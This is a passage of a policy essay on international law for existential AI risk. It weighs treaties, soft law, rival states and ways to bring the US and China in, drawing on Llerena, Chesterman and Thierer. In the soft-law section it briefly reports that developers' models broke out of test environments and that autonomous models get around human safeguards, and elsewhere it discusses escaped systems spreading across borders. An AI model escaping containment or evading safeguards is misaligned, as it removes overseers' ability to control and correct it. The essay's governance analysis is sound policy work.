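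The label does matter for Wilson's rule that states should guard against the worst case however unlikely it is. If the worst case were 50 deaths, a regulator would have to consider its probability, because almost any factory or airport could conceivably cause an accident on that scale. Ignoring probability is easier to defend when the loss would be irreversible, and so is a halt to all work on superintelligence. Llerena describes a ban as giving up some benefits in order to keep the option of waiting until researchers know how to make such systems safe. Those benefits could include cures for diseases, and giving them up would be hard to justify for an ordinary industrial risk. Llerena also thinks the United States is extremely unlikely to agree to a ban.

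If legal duties applied only to risks classified as existential, some very dangerous models could escape them. Llerena adopts Ord's definition of existential risk, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and leaves lesser risks to other institutions. Yet the regime is also meant to prevent people from using AI to make biological weapons, and humanity could recover from most pandemics. A developer could argue that the treaty did not cover its model because the model might help to kill 100 million people but could not end civilisation. Chesterman's test of whether a system can be controlled avoids this argument, and inspectors could collect evidence on it.

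States could instead put the label in a treaty's preamble, which sets out its purpose. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty cites "the devastation that would be visited upon all mankind by a nuclear war" in its preamble, but its duties concern weapons, materials and inspections. Preambles have some legal effect, because lawyers must interpret a treaty in light of its context and purpose. An AI treaty written this way could recognise the danger of extinction without making anyone prove it before an inspection.

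### Rival states or a global authority

Lerner, a critic of global regulation, argues that competing nation-states handle existential threats better than a global authority would. Competition lets governments try different policies and learn from one another, whereas a global regulator's mistake would affect every country. Rival laboratories in several countries produced COVID-19 vaccines within a year. A world authority strong enough to control AI might also be strong enough to oppress people, and a permanent global tyranny would itself be an existential catastrophe under the broader definitions.

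This works best when each country's mistakes mainly harm that country. If a system could escape and spread, everyone would be exposed to the least careful project. If ten countries each ran a project with an independent 1% chance of releasing an unstoppable system, the chance of at least one release would be almost 10%. Wilson also fears that competing countries would give up safeguards to move faster.

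States can remain rivals and still accept a common programme with a narrow aim, as they did to eradicate smallpox. A vaccine had existed since the late eighteenth century, but as Chesterman recounts, the world eradicated the disease only in 1980, after more than a decade of joint action. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on this while competing in almost everything else. The danger of oppression is a serious objection to Wilson's regulator, which could ban technologies in every country, but a much weaker one to an agency that relies on national governments to enforce a few red lines.

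### Soft law instead of a treaty

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, argued in 2023 that a global regulator for AI would be unwise and unlikely to work. He thought many countries would never give up capabilities that their adversaries were developing. He preferred constant communication among governments, developers and professional bodies, together with soft law such as codes of conduct and technical standards. Some international agreements could still deal with malicious uses.

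The best precedent for this approach is a 1975 meeting of more than a hundred biologists at Asilomar, California. They agreed on safety guidelines for gene-splicing and deferred the most dangerous experiments, and many countries soon turned the guidelines into laws or funding conditions. In 2017 AI researchers met at the same place and adopted principles for AI, but these had much less effect. Chesterman explains that almost all the biologists worked for public institutions and trusted one another to respect a pause. There are more AI developers, and they compete for customers, so it is harder to tell whether they follow a shared norm.

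In September 2026, UN human rights chief Volker Türk called voluntary self-regulation "nowhere near sufficient" to address AI's existing harms or autonomous models that get around human safeguards. According to Global Issues, OpenAI and Anthropic had both announced by then that their models had broken out of test environments. Self-regulation also leaves the main decisions with a few company leaders. Türk had told the Human Rights Council a week earlier that a handful of men held almost unlimited power over AI, The Next Web reports.

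The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Chesterman agrees with Thierer that industry should write most technical standards, because it can revise them faster than legislators can change the law. Soft law can also lead to a treaty. States relied on the IAEA's nonbinding safety standards, and after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster they turned some of that guidance into treaties. Thierer's argument is weakest for the red lines, because a company that expects a rival to cross one has a strong incentive to cross it first, and a code of conduct does little to reduce that incentive.

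### Whether international law is the right tool

Under a "problem-solving" approach proposed in 2026, the first question is instead whether international law is the right tool. This is useful because "AI risk" includes problems that need different solutions. National law can deal with a chatbot that harms its users. The few countries that make advanced chips and the machines to produce them could agree among themselves to control exports. If the danger is a race between two governments, those two may make more progress in private talks than in a conference of 190 states.

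A treaty is more clearly the right tool when one state's carelessness endangers others and no state can protect itself alone, as when an AI system escapes across borders. States would need to agree before an emergency on whom to warn, what information to share and who may shut down a server that people in another country depend on. Governments could also use the debate over which tool to choose as an excuse for delay. The customary duty to prevent harm to other states already applies in some form, so they can't choose to have no international law on the subject.

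### What the label may cost

Critics fear that talk of extinction distracts from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions, fraud and surveillance. In 2025, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this claim in experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about catastrophic AI risks made participants more worried about those risks, but no less worried about present harms.

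The experiments measured public opinion, not how governments spend their time. A small foreign ministry may have one or two AI specialists, who can't attend separate talks on superintelligence and fraud in the same week. A regime like Llerena's, which deals only with existential risks, would worsen this problem unless it shared staff and meetings with other work on AI. Some measures address both existential risks and other harms from AI. If a treaty required incident reports, for instance, officials would learn about discriminatory software as well as escaped models, if the definition of an incident covered both.

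The label may reduce support for regulation more among poorer countries. Many of them want better access to AI, and a treaty against existential risk could look like a way for the leading countries to keep their advantage. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty created that kind of division. Five states kept their weapons and promised to negotiate disarmament, while the others accepted inspections. Llerena asks whether AI regulation would produce a similar two-tier system and leaves the question open. A bargain like Chesterman's would help only if poorer countries received the promised benefits. The IAEA's members heard early promises of electricity "too cheap to meter", but most of them gained more from nuclear medicine and agriculture than from power stations.

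### Binding the leading AI states

No regime would control the most serious risks without the United States and China. Chesterman observed in 2021 that both countries were especially wary of being constrained by outside bodies, and the United States has since rejected international controls on AI. Even a willing American president could ratify a treaty only if two-thirds of the senators voting supported it. Llerena adds that a ban on releasing models without a licence might face a challenge under the US Constitution's protection of free speech.

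An AI treaty could put pressure on countries to join by restricting trade in advanced chips with those that don't. The Montreal Protocol similarly restricts trade in the chemicals it controls with states that have not joined, which gave them a strong reason to do so. American companies design most advanced chips, a Taiwanese company makes the great majority, and a Dutch company has a near-monopoly on the most advanced machines for printing their circuits. Restrictions would therefore put pressure on almost every country except the United States, whose participation matters most. Taiwan is not a member of the UN and normally cannot join UN treaties, so an agency built on Llerena's plan would need another way to include the main manufacturer.

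The United States and China might reach a smaller agreement first. The United States and the Soviet Union largely settled the text of the Non-Proliferation Treaty between themselves before most other states signed it. Washington and Beijing would each still want proof that the other was complying, and software is difficult to inspect.

Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) warns that rapid progress may become politically feasible only in a crisis, when the consequences of inaction are too great to ignore. The history of nuclear safety supports this. The Soviet Union at first kept quiet about the explosion at Chernobyl in April 1986, but by September governments had adopted a treaty that requires states to report such accidents. Chesterman expects states to accept a similar duty soon after the first true AI emergency, if not before.

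Waiting for a crisis before regulating AI is reasonable only if the first crisis is small enough to survive and learn from. Diplomats could draft a short treaty on emergency warnings and mutual assistance now, so that governments could adopt it within weeks of an accident. The treaty would place little burden on the leading AI states, and they would not have to agree on whether AI could end humanity.
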